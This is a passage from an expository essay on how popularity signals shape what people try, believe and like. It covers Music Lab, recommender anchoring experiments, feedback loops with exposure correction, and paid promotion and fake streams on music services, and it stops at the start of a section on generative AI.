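$A_i$ is the song's title appeal, measured as its share of all plays in the condition without counts, where visitors could choose only by name. $V_i$ measures how much attention the song's current position attracts, and $D_i$ is its number of downloads so far. In the second step, the visitor downloads the song with a fixed probability $q_i$, the share of plays that led to a download in the condition without counts. Krumme and colleagues call this the song's quality, though "download rate" is more neutral. $D_i$ doesn't affect the second step, but each download raises the song's chance of being played next time, so early luck can lead to more plays and downloads later.

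The number $\alpha$ sets how long song names matter to which songs people play. The title appeals add up to 1, so, leaving position aside, the names have a total weight of $\alpha$ and the download counts have a total weight equal to all the downloads so far. Krumme and colleagues got the best fit with $\alpha$ at 200 for the sorted list and 900 for the grid. A world ended with about 1,000 downloads, so the counts outweighed the names after about a fifth of the downloads in the sorted market, but only near the end in the grid market. If two songs have average names and equally good positions, but one has 30 downloads and the other has 5, the first is 3.7 times as likely to be played in the model of the sorted market and about twice as likely in the model of the grid.

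The simulation, which had one adjustable number per experiment, came close to the results of the real sorted-list worlds. Its average Gini coefficient was 0.52, compared with 0.51 in the real worlds, and its unpredictability was 0.012, compared with 0.0127. It fit the grid results less well, with a Gini coefficient of 0.40 compared with 0.35 and unpredictability of 0.0072 compared with 0.008.

Krumme and colleagues also ran the simulated sorted market for 100,000 plays, forty times its real length. Downloads rose from about 39 per hundred plays to 51, because the songs that people tended to download built up higher counts and then got more plays. The market corrected itself in this way even though the counts in the model never change anyone's opinion of a song. The worlds still differed at the end, with unpredictability at 0.0083, whereas it had almost vanished in simulated worlds without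 counts.

### Why the two-step model leaves the question open

The case for leaving the counts out of the second step rests on a correlation. Across the 48 songs, title appeal explained almost none of the variation in download rate ($R^2 = 0.012$), and Krumme and colleagues conclude that social influence did not affect people's perception of quality. But the figure comes from the independent condition of the sorted-list experiment, where nobody saw a count. It shows that bands with attractive names were no better than others at making songs people wanted to keep, but it can't show whether seeing a count would have changed which songs people kept.

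The good fit doesn't show that popularity changes only what people try, either. A model in which a high count also slightly raised the download rate might have fitted just as well, and Krumme and colleagues don't compare the two models.

A better test would randomly vary one song's count and measure what share of the people who played it went on to download it. The 2005 inversion came close, since Salganik and Watts assigned the starting counts themselves. If counts changed only what people played, visitors to the inverted worlds, who were steered towards weaker songs, should have downloaded a smaller share of the songs they played than visitors who saw no counts. Overall, they downloaded a slightly larger share, which is a faint hint that counts also changed what people liked, but the differences were under one percentage point and could easily be due to chance.

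Even a song-by-song comparison would have a problem, because a song's position affects who plays it. Someone who scrolls past 47 titles to play the last one may have been drawn by its name, while someone who plays the top song may just be browsing. To avoid this, an experimenter has to give everyone the same thing to watch or hear and vary only what they are told about it.

### Ratings that follow a displayed number

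In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users of MovieLens, a noncommercial website that recommends films based on users' ratings, to rate again some films they had rated before. When the site showed no prediction, people largely repeated their old ratings. When it showed a "predicted" rating one point above or below the old one, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction. Users could tell that something was wrong with the altered predictions, and according to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*, they lost trust over time in a system that showed false ones.

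These users had seen the films long before, so the displayed number may have filled a gap in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, removed that possibility by having people rate things they had just watched or read. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy. Most of them read an invented prediction, attributed to a recommender system, that they would rate it either 4.5 or 1.5 out of 5. Some read the prediction before the episode and others afterwards, and some were also told that the system was in its early stages and its prediction tentative. The table gives the average ratings from people who saw a prediction. Those who saw none gave the episode an average of 3.22.

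| When and how viewers saw the prediction | Told 4.5 | Told 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Before the episode, from an untested system | 3.08 | 2.83 |

The gap in the first row is 0.70 of a star, or 0.71 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium to large effect. This is *anchoring*, in which a person's judgement ends up too close to a number they saw first. The gap in the last row is only a quarter of a star, too small to distinguish from chance with groups of about thirty. So the viewers gave the number less weight when they had reason to doubt it.

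In a second experiment, with 197 people and different programmes, Adomavicius and colleagues raised or lowered a working recommender's real predictions by 1.5 points. On average, viewers shown the raised number rated their programme 0.40 points above the unaltered prediction, and those shown the lowered number rated it 0.12 below, an effect of 0.53 standard deviations. Accurate predictions made no difference.

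In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes beside predictions that were off by −1.5 to +1.5 points. For each point of error, ratings moved an average of 0.35 of a point in the same direction. The effect varied a lot between people, and a few people's ratings moved away from the displayed number. The published version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), describes the effect as continuous and linear. So a prediction that is one star too high will look only about 0.65 of a star too high once the person has rated the item.

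### A changed rating or a changed feeling

The viewers who saw the number after the episode are the most informative. It came too late to change how much they had enjoyed watching, yet it moved their ratings about as far as it did for viewers who saw it beforehand. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the anchoring probably happens while people are deciding on a rating. That seems right for most of the effect, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate extra effect on the viewing itself.

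Other experiments by the same team support this reading. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, they displayed predictions as graphics instead of numerals, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. They attribute part of the bias to scale compatibility, meaning that the prediction and the answer use the same units. Someone who has just read "4.5 out of 5" already has a number in mind when asked for a rating out of 5. That part of the bias affects how people report their enjoyment.

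If seeing a rating matters so much, a plain chart should have less effect, because it shows only ranks. The team tested this in *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021), using lists of items picked for the person and lists of items other users had rated highest. In three laboratory experiments, neither kind of list produced a discernible bias in what people said they liked. This is probably the best evidence for Krumme's conclusion, though it comes from a different team with a different method. It is also relevant to the false-chart listener, who saw song A at the top of a list but no prediction of how much she would enjoy it.

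By contrast, ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the abstract of a research talk, reports that displayed recommendations also change how much people are willing to pay. Willingness to pay isn't measured in stars, so scale compatibility can't fully explain the effect. But a person may pay more for something because she expects more from it, which is a change of belief.

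People gave all these ratings soon after learning the number, so the ratings can't show whether the viewers who were told 4.5 still thought better of the comedy a week later, or whether any of them watched another episode.

### One extra vote

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), took place on a working news site where readers vote comments up or down. MIT News describes the site as similar to Reddit and puts the sample at 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly assigned each comment to start with an extra positive vote, an extra negative vote, or no extra vote.

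One extra positive vote made further positive votes 32 percent more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25 percent on average. If 50 of every thousand readers would have voted for a comment anyway, a 32 percent increase would raise that to 66. Each of those votes could then influence later readers.

The extra negative vote had no such effect. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* (Acerbi 2016) recounts that it brought more negative votes, but also enough positive ones to cancel them out. If a visible score simply pulled opinions towards it, the negative vote should have had as much effect as the positive one. Muchnik and colleagues point to turnout instead, because an altered score of either kind drew more votes and voters on the site tended to be positive.

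It is hard to tell from these results how much readers liked the comments. A reader who sees a decent comment at −1 may vote for it because she thinks it deserves better, even if she would have scrolled past it with no score and her opinion of it is the same either way. Some of the readers who voted for comments with a false positive vote may have enjoyed them more, but we can't identify those readers from their votes. The comments' final ratings remained higher, but this doesn't show that any reader's opinion changed for long, since each vote records only a moment.

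### Brain scans

In *Neural Mechanisms of the Influence of Popularity on Adolescent Ratings of Music* (2010), Gregory Berns and colleagues played short clips of little-known songs to adolescents in a brain scanner. The participants rated each clip, then heard it again, usually with a sign of how popular the song was, and gave a second rating. Seeing the popularity changed their ratings. Activity in the caudate nucleus, a region involved in reward, correlated with how much they said they liked a song. But the participants who tended to change their ratings showed more activity in the anterior insula and anterior cingulate, which researchers associate with arousal and unpleasant feelings. Berns and colleagues suggest that people feel uncomfortable when their preferences differ from others', and change their ratings to relieve the discomfort. This would be normative influence, in Deutsch and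 Gerard's terms.

Jamil Zaki, Jessica Schirmer and Jason Mitchell reached a different conclusion in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value* (2011). Their participants rated the attractiveness of faces, saw ratings that supposedly came from their peers, and then rated the faces again in a scanner. The second ratings moved towards the peers' ratings, and activity shifted in the same direction in the nucleus accumbens and orbitofrontal cortex, two regions that respond to how much a person values something. Zaki and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the faces had really become more or less attractive to the participants.

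Neither study is strong evidence on its own. Both rely on inferring feelings from activity in brain regions that are active in many situations. The nucleus accumbens might respond because the participant now finds a face prettier, or because agreeing with other people is mildly satisfying. The two experiments also used different materials, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

Both also measured the change within a short time. A later experiment, done without a scanner, tested how long such a change lasts. In *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days* (2014), Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu had people rate faces, told them what others thought, and asked for new ratings after one day, three days, a week or three months. The effect lasted no more than three days. A change that survives for a day or more, with nobody repeating the group's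 opinion, is unlikely to be mere politeness, but it is still far from a lasting taste.

### Hearing it again

Popularity can also change what people like indirectly, through repeated exposure. A song at the top of a chart gets played more, and people often grow fonder of things they encounter repeatedly, whether or not they know those things are popular. Robert Zajonc named this the mere-exposure effect in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). He showed people items such as nonsense words and photographs of faces up to 25 times, and they gave more favourable ratings to the ones they had seen more often. Robert Bornstein's review of more than 200 such experiments, *Exposure and Affect* (1989), found that the effect was larger when some time had passed between the exposure and the rating. In this respect, it seems more durable than conformity.

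But repetition doesn't always make people like something more. In *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (2004), Karl Szpunar, Glenn Schellenberg and Patricia Pliner found that people who heard music in the background while doing something else liked it more the more often it had played. People who listened closely to realistic music liked it more at first, then less as the repetitions continued. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Aaron Meskin and colleagues showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics despise. The more often the students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Because exposure doesn't make people like everything, a more appealing option has some protection against one that is shown more often.

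A popularity count that at first changes only what someone plays will change what she likes next month if she keeps playing it. Music Lab couldn't detect this effect because its visitors came once and most played only a few songs. Krumme's two-step model could therefore be entirely right about a single visit and still leave out a large effect of popularity on taste.

### Beliefs and tastes on MovieLens

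A recommendation may make a person more eager to watch a film by giving them a new belief about it, or only by reminding them that it exists. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month field experiment with 1,006 MovieLens users, designed to separate these two effects.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films that the site predicted the user would like most and sorted them into blocks of three with nearly equal predictions. They randomly assigned one film from each block to a control group, one to an exposure-only group and one to a recommendation group. The site recommended films only from the recommendation group. When users visited, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films from the exposure-only and recommendation groups. For each film they had not seen, users predicted how they would rate it and said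 how sure they were. The survey also served as the exposure, because answering the questions made users think about a film without telling them that anyone recommended it.

On the stricter of two measures, users watched about 1.2 percent of the control films. Exposure alone added 0.2 of a percentage point, and recommendation added a further 1.8, for a total of 3.2 percent. These figures cover blocks in which the site had shown at least one of the films. On the looser measure, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation 1.3. Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations do much more than expose people to films.

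The survey supports part of their explanation. Users were more likely to watch films they expected to rate highly and films they felt sure about. They felt more sure about films that many others had rated. Recommendations also led users to look for information, raising the chance that a user would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2 percent. The survey alone didn't raise that chance.

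The direct effect on beliefs was small. On average, a recommendation neither made users more certain about a film nor brought their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. It did both only for users who had been very unsure, and even for the most uncertain, the estimates imply a shift of about 0.05 of a star. An extra star of expected quality is associated with about a one-percentage-point higher chance of watching a film, so a shift of 0.05 would explain very little of the 1.8 points. Aridor and colleagues rightly note that their test is conservative, because films that users watched straight away dropped out of the survey, and beliefs may have changed most about those films. But some of the 1.8 points may instead come from better exposure, since a recommended film appeared on the home page with a predicted rating and a link to its trailer, whereas an exposure-only film appeared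 in a questionnaire with no link.

The survey asked about films people hadn't seen, so it measured their beliefs about the films, not whether they liked them. A test of liking would compare users' ratings of recommended and control films after they had watched them, and would account for how a recommendation also changes who watches. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) makes such data public, so researchers can compare what people expected of a film with what they later thought of it.

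### How well the evidence supports each change

Very strong evidence shows that popularity changes what people try. Randomized experiments with thousands of people, in both artificial markets and working websites, found large effects, especially for the leading song on Music Lab's sorted list.

There is good evidence that signals also change beliefs, but less evidence about how much. The clearest evidence is that television viewers gave less weight to a prediction from an untested system, as people do with weak evidence. On MovieLens the measured shift was tiny, but those users had already rated more than a hundred films each and probably knew their own tastes. A newcomer choosing among 48 unknown bands can learn more from a signal than they could.

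A displayed rating reliably changes what people say they like. In the joke experiment, people's ratings shifted by about a third of a point for each point of error in the displayed rating. The evidence that displayed ratings change enjoyment is much weaker, and the effect of others' opinions on ratings of faces faded within days. Popularity probably changes what people like mainly through repetition. Decades of experiments support the effect of repetition on liking, but few of them started with a popularity signal and followed people until they had acquired a taste.

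These experiments hardly measure the value people get from sharing an experience with others, because Music Lab visitors couldn't discuss the songs with one another and the television viewers each watched in private in a laboratory.

The most likely explanation for the false-chart listener's fondness for song A is that the chart led her to try it and she grew to like it over a month of hearing it. If so, her fondness is real and may well last.

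## How recommenders learn from popularity they produced

As the listener who saw the false chart grew fond of song A, the music service recorded her plays. It used them to choose songs for her and for people with similar histories, some of whom had never seen the false chart. A recommender can thus treat the result of an accident as evidence of what people like.

### One turn of the loop

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the behaviour from which the system next learns. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, describe a cycle in which people's choices supply the data that train a recommender, and its suggestions then influence their next choices. On a music service, one turn has five steps:

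1. The service logs what people play, skip, save and download.
2. It trains a model to predict these actions.
3. It ranks songs by the predictions.
4. It exposes people to the songs at the top of the ranking.
5. It logs what they do with those songs.

The second log covers only the songs the service chose to show. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a Chinese short-video platform that shows the average user about 400 videos a day, out of billions. The platform gets no direct evidence of what that user would have thought of the others.

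Suppose songs A and B are equally good, in that half of the people who hear either one download it. By luck, A gets 80 of the first 100 plays and B gets 20, so A gets 40 downloads and B gets 10. Anyone who looks only at the downloads will correctly conclude that A is four times as popular, but will wrongly conclude that listeners like it more. If the service hands out the next 100 plays in proportion to downloads, A gets 80 plays and 40 downloads again. Each new count will seem to confirm the last for as long as the service keeps this rule.

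If B were better, and 60 percent of its listeners downloaded it, the outcome would depend on how the service turned downloads into plays. If the service divides each batch of 100 plays in proportion to downloads from the previous batch, B's plays rise from 20 to 23 to 26, and B overtakes A in the ninth batch. But if the service always gives 80 plays to whichever song had more downloads last time, A gets 40 downloads and B gets 12 in every batch, so B never catches up, which is a case of lock-in.

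### Dividing by exposure

The service can avoid the mistake about A and B by taking account of how many people heard each song. A standard method is inverse propensity weighting, which statisticians devised for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. Tobias Schnabel and colleagues applied it to recommenders in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). The propensity $e_{n,i}$ is the probability that the service plays song $i$ to listener $n$. Let $y_{n,i}$ be 1 if that listener heard the song and downloaded it, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ listeners, the estimated appeal of the song is

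$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{y_{n,i}}{e_{n,i}}$$

In the example, each of 100 listeners hears A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2. Dividing each song's downloads by its probability of being heard gives 40 / 0.8 = 50 for A and 10 / 0.2 = 50 for B. Dividing each result by the 100 listeners gives the correct figure of 50 percent for both songs.

Dividing each song's downloads by its plays is simpler and works here, but it fails when the service chooses which listeners hear a song. Suppose half of the 100 listeners are folk fans, and 80 percent of the folk fans but only 20 percent of the others would download A. The service plays A to folk fans with probability 0.9 and to the others with probability 0.1. It gets about 37 downloads from 50 plays, a rate of 74 percent. The weighted formula gives (36 / 0.9 + 1 / 0.1) / 100, or 50 percent, which is the share of all 100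 listeners who would download A.

The correction makes the service depend heavily on a few people. One extra download raises B's estimate by 5 percentage points but A's by only 1.25, so a couple of unusual listeners can make B look like a hit. If nobody heard a song, the correction can't produce an estimate for it. The service therefore has to play some songs to people who would not otherwise get them and record the probabilities it used.

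Without such a correction, a recommender has *popularity bias*. In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt (2025) describes this as the statistical bias that comes from failing to correct for propensity. Other researchers use the term more loosely for any tendency to favour popular items, even when this does some good.

### When exposure has changed the listener

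Now suppose that A's early plays made people like it more, so that 60 percent of listeners download it. Out of 80 plays, A gets 48 downloads, and 48 / 0.8 = 60. The formula puts A's appeal at 60 percent and B's at 50. The service has adjusted for exposure correctly, but A still scores higher because of its early plays.

The 60 percent figure is right for predicting how many of today's listeners will download A. But to find out which song people would have preferred had the service treated the two alike, we also need to know how B would have done after the same early plays. If B would also have reached 60 percent, A owes its whole lead to the service, and if B would have reached 70, the service has the songs in the wrong order. Weighting can't settle this, because it only makes some observations count for more than others, and the service has no observations of B after the early plays that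 A got.

To get them, the service would have to promote A to some randomly chosen listeners for several weeks and B to others, then compare how many came to like each song. The service could do this for two songs, but not for every pair in a catalogue of millions.

The problem should be small in a market like Music Lab, where people came only once and correcting for exposure would probably have removed most of the distortion. It should be much larger on a service that plays someone the same song every morning for a month.

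### A field test of the loop

Luo, Yao and Zhang studied how a short-video platform's recommender responded to a small, randomly assigned change. In spring 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it raised the ranking score of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10 percent of users. Each user got at most one boosted clip, because the boost stopped as soon as one had appeared.

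Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the boosted group received a reminder, against 2 percent of the other group. Late-night use rose 14.75 percent in the boosted group, and total use rose 2.18 percent. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1 percent higher for six weeks after the boost ended, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

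Their explanation is that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content, and so had never collected evidence that they wanted more. The boost forced it to try. People watched, the system updated its picture of their tastes, and their feeds changed after the campaign was over. To test this, Luo and colleagues split what people watched into two parts:

$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of recommended videos played}$$

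The first part, the mix of videos the system recommended, shifted towards categories that celebrity fans had tended to see before the experiment. The second part, the share of recommended videos that users chose to play, rose in nearly every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content. If the clips had only advertised celebrities, that share should have risen more in the categories celebrity fans had tended to see. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change.

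The experiment is good evidence that a brief change in exposure can alter a feed for weeks, but weaker evidence about why. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations rose 3.9 percent for games and 3 percent for astrology, but only 0.6 percent for celebrity entertainment itself, which is odd if the system had discovered a hidden taste for celebrities. The estimates also imply that a single clip nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw it because of the boost. The published standard errors treat each person's eight days as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are, but the increases during the campaign are large enough to survive even the most severe correction.

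Luo and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out a change in people's willingness to watch. When people play a larger share of the recommended videos, the system may have matched their existing tastes more closely, or their tastes may have moved towards the videos. The logs would look the same either way. Luo and colleagues prefer the first explanation, which they call a discovery of "latent" demand, but the experiment did not measure people's tastes separately from their viewing, or whether they were glad to have stayed up.

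### When it helps to rank by popularity

A recommender that ignored popularity altogether would throw away useful information, since people often find good things before an algorithm does. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, built a simple model to find out how much weight popularity should get. It has 1,000 items, each with a quality $q$ between 0 and 1, which corresponds to a song's appeal in Music Lab. With probability $b$ the next person chooses by popularity, and otherwise by quality:

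$$P(\text{item } i) = b\,\frac{r_i^{-c}}{\sum_j r_j^{-c}} + (1-b)\,\frac{q_i}{\sum_j q_j}$$

Item $i$ has popularity rank $r_i$, where 1 is the most popular. The exploration cost $c$ sets how quickly attention falls down the list. At $c = 0$, a person choosing by popularity is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 items. The top item gets about 13 percent of these choices at $c = 1$ and about 83 percent at $c = 3$.

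The average quality of the chosen items is two thirds when nobody uses popularity, but falls to one half, the same as choosing at random, when everybody does. In simulations of 100 million choices, popularity lowered average quality when people looked far down the list ($c$ below 1) and when they hardly looked past the top ($c = 3$). In the second case, items that happened to lead early kept their lead because better ones had little chance to catch up. But with $c$ around 1, average quality was highest when about 30 percent of choices were based on popularity.

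Popularity can help in this model because people choosing by quality are not very selective. They choose an item of quality 0.5 half as often as a perfect one. Once enough of these choices have moved good items up the list, a popularity ranking leads more people to the best ones. But any use of popularity made the ranking reflect quality less accurately, though the loss was small at moderate values of $b$.

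Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate $c$ from how often people respond to items in each position, and then tune $b$ to match. This is practical, but the best value of $b$ depends on the model's other assumptions, including how selective people are without popularity signals. The model also fixes every item's quality at the start. If repeated exposure makes people like an item more, its quality is no longer a single value that the platform can recover.

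The inverted charts in Music Lab did harm partly because the site used download counts twice, once as a number beside the title and again to sort the list. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, kept the visible counts but changed the sorting. They simulated a market with Krumme's two-step model. Their ranking estimates the chance that a play leads to a download:

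$$\hat{q}_i = \frac{\text{downloads in an initial trial} + D_i}{m + S_i}$$

Here $m$ is the number of plays in the trial (10 in the simulations), $D_i$ is the song's downloads since then, and $S_i$ is its plays. The formula makes a simple correction for exposure. In the example at the start of this section, A's 40 downloads from 80 plays and B's 10 from 20 give the same estimate, apart from the trial data. The program then arranges the list to maximize expected downloads from the next visitor, given each song's estimated quality, the appeal of its name, its visible count and the prominence of each position.

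In 400 simulated markets with 50 songs, this ranking produced far more downloads than sorting by download count. It also reliably found the best song when the attractiveness of a song's name was unrelated to its quality, whereas sorting by count sometimes left that song with very few downloads. When the best songs had the least attractive names, this ranking promoted one of the top four but not always the best. Abeliuk and colleagues also proved that, once the songs' true qualities are known, expected downloads per visitor never fall over time under this ranking, and that showing download counts does at least as well as any ranking without them.

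So visible popularity doesn't have to make a market worse, but it still makes success unequal, and in these simulations the better ranking produced even larger hits. Whether that inequality matters depends on what one wants from the market. For example, a musician who makes the second-best song may reasonably object if the best one gets ten times the downloads.

However, the guarantee is about downloads. Abeliuk and colleagues assume that a song's download count affects only what people play, and say that their results still hold if each download also makes the song seem better to later listeners. The ranking could then increase downloads either by finding appealing songs or by making songs more appealing. A seller should welcome both, but the proof doesn't distinguish between them.

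### What happens to variety

Recommenders may make users more alike, even though they can give each person a different list rather than showing everyone the same favourites, as a chart does. In the influential paper *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated recommenders that repeatedly retrained on behaviour they had already influenced. They found that users became more alike without matching gains in how well the items suited them.

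More recent simulations start from real purchase and listening records. Barlacchi and colleagues used data on 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of Last.fm, a site that records what people listen to. They ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months, retraining each monthly. An adoption rate from 0 to 1 set how often people took an item from the recommended list instead of choosing for themselves.

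By the end of the Last.fm simulations, people who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly over the artists they played. On Amazon this effect was weak, but purchases across the whole population became more concentrated. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for items rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. When adoption rose from 0.2 to 0.8, sales of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36 percent, and sales of electrical outlets fell by 86 percent. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, sent more people to obscure items. Concentration on Last.fm changed much less, and its most popular artists gained plays mainly from people who already listened to them.

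Barlacchi and colleagues also found that individual variety fell steadily from month to month at every adoption rate. Their conclusion that the feedback loop narrows what each person consumes seems too strong, because variety fell even at an adoption rate of zero, where people ignored the recommender completely. The decline must then have come from the rule for simulated people's own choices, which drew 40 percent of the options from globally popular items and another 40 percent from things the person had chosen before. The comparison between adoption rates is better evidence about recommenders, and it shows that their effect on variety depends on the algorithm and the catalogue.

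The people who make songs and videos respond to recommenders too. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which creators gradually adjust their content to the audience the recommender sends them. When the recommender matches each user as closely as possible, the creators form clusters. When it draws on the opinions of a wider social circle, there is less clustering but also less satisfaction, measured by how close the content is to the user's opinion.

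### Minority tastes and noisy measurements

Even a recommender designed only to serve its users can neglect people with unusual tastes, because it has to guess who they are. Suppose 10 of 100 listeners want folk and 90 want pop, and the service has a signal that identifies each person's taste correctly 80 percent of the time. The signal identifies 8 of the 10 folk listeners as folk listeners, but also 18 of the 90 pop listeners. Anyone identified as a folk listener is therefore more likely to want pop. If the service gives each person what they most probably want, it plays pop to all 100.

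Haupt studies the general problem. When the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for both groups, folk's share of recommendations shrinks as the errors grow. If 10 percent of listeners want folk, its share is about 6 percent when the spread is half the distance between the two tastes, and under 1 percent when the spread equals that distance. When the errors differ between groups, folk's share can range from zero to twice the share of people who want it.

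Minority content can get more than its proportional share even when the errors are symmetric, so Haupt's theorem that it never does is not quite right. If the signal in the example were right 95 percent of the time for both groups, 9.5 folk listeners and 4.5 pop listeners would look like folk listeners. Most of that group would want folk, so the service would play folk to all 14, although only 10 people in the hundred want it. Haupt's broader point still holds, because a noisy enough signal does push the service towards what most people like.

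Haupt's recommender makes one decision from one signal. In a feedback loop, the harm could build up, because a folk fan who hears only pop produces a listening history full of pop. The service would then need to play her some folk to discover its mistake.

### Playlists and paid placement

The early leads described so far came from luck, but someone with influence over exposure can create one on purpose. In *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* (2018), the economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel estimated how much this can be worth by looking for sudden changes in a song's streams when Spotify added it to a major playlist or removed it. Being added to Today's Top Hits, which had 18.5 million followers at the time, brought a song almost 20 million extra streams, worth between $116,000 and $163,000. Being on the New Music Friday lists also substantially raised a new song's chance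 of success, even if the artist was new.

These streams come from real people, some of whom surely like what they hear. But a recommender that trains on total plays, without recording which came from a playlist, will treat all 20 million as evidence of the song's appeal. An editor's decision then affects recommendations to people who have never opened the playlist.

Record labels can also accept lower royalties on songs they want Spotify to favour, through a feature called Discovery Mode. In a statement reported by Rolling Stone, Spotify called it a way to flag priority songs for "algorithmic consideration" in radio, autoplay and certain mixes. Spotify said the feature doesn't buy plays or affect editorial playlists, and that the company discloses the arrangement in the app and on its website.

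If Spotify cut a song's royalty by 30 percent, the song would need about 43 percent more plays in those settings to earn the same amount. Some songs may get them, but people listen for a limited number of hours. If every label signed up, their songs would compete on the same terms as before but earn less per play. The incentive resembles the one that led bands to fake downloads in the earlier example, except that here the service keeps the royalties the labels give up.

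In November 2025, Spotify subscriber Genevieve Capolongo sued the company in New York. The complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), calls Discovery Mode a modern form of payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play records. Capolongo said she preferred music outside the mainstream and had believed that recommendations reflected her preferences, but kept getting major-label songs. Spotify called the suit "nonsense". According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*, a federal judge permanently dismissed the class claims on April 30, 2026, and sent Capolongo's own claim to arbitration because she had accepted terms of use that required it. The judge did not decide whether the recommendations were misleading. Legal Newsline reported that Texas attorney general Ken Paxton had begun investigating whether Spotify and other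 services take bribes to promote artists.

Labels can also pay people outside the service to promote their music. In *Music influencers are getting paid to promote songs*, Gomez Sarmiento (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that some influencers take money to promote songs without telling their followers. If someone hears a song in a paid video and looks it up on a music service, the search looks unprompted in the service's records.

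### Bought plays and the law

The effect of fake plays depends on how a service ranks songs. Suppose the band behind song B buys 100 plays from a bot farm, a network of automated accounts. If the service ranks by plays, B goes from 20 to 120 and overtakes A. If it ranks by downloads per play and the bots don't download anything, B's rate falls from 50 percent to 8 percent, so the purchase hurts the song. But if the bots download the song each time, the rate rises to 92 percent. Exposure correction therefore penalizes fraud that fakes only plays, but makes fraud that also fakes downloads more effective. It also gives the most weight to downloads of songs few people have heard, so forged downloads have the most effect on those songs.

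In a second lawsuit against Spotify, also from November 2025, the rapper RBX accused the company of ignoring large numbers of fake streams, using Drake's streaming figures as the main example. RBX did not sue Drake or accuse him of wrongdoing. According to RAIN News' *Class action vs. Spotify dismissed by judge*, RBX questioned 37 billion streams and attributed more than 250,000 of them to a bot farm in Turkey. That is less than a thousandth of one percent of the total, so the example is weak evidence of how common fraud was.

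A judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 and again, permanently, that October. Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good* reports that the judge found Spotify had no duty to protect artists from third-party misconduct, and rejected the claim that it enforced its fraud rules selectively to favour popular acts. ROMBO Magazine's *Judge Permanently Dismisses Lawsuit Accusing Spotify of Ignoring Fake Drake Streams* (2026) adds that RBX had not shown the kind of harm that a negligence claim requires. These findings don't establish how many of the streams were real.

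US law deals more directly with the people who trade in fake popularity. In August 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the country's main consumer protection agency, adopted a rule against fake reviews that also covers "fake indicators of social media influence", such as followers, views, plays and likes that come from bots, hijacked accounts or other sources that don't reflect a real person's activity. Since October 2024 the rule has prohibited people from selling indicators that they knew or should have known were fake, and that buyers could use to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose. Similar restrictions apply to buyers, and violators can face civil penalties.

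The rule would clearly cover a band that buys fake followers to impress a concert promoter. It is less clear whether a play count on a music service measures "social media influence". The rule also imposes duties on buyers and sellers, and does not require a platform to remove the effects of fake plays from a model it has already trained.

The rule also doesn't cover popularity that begins with paid exposure but comes from real listeners. If a label uses Discovery Mode and a million people play its song, and some download it, the play count is still accurate. To find out how many would have chosen the song without the promotion, the service would need to record which plays the promotion caused and withhold the promotion from some listeners at random.

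## How generative AI learns from approval and popularity

A recommender can misjudge what people would like, but it can only choose among songs that somebody has already made. A generative model writes the song itself, and popularity can influence what it writes at four stages:

1. The model learns to predict text from a huge collection, in which famous works appear far more often than obscure ones.
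2. Developers pay people to compare its answers, and those people may favour styles they already know.
3. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers may train later versions on the clicks.
4. Developers try a new version on some users, and may release it partly because people use it more.

Popularity can influence any of these stages even if nobody sees a download count, because raters and users formed their tastes partly on what was popular before.

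### Fame in the training text

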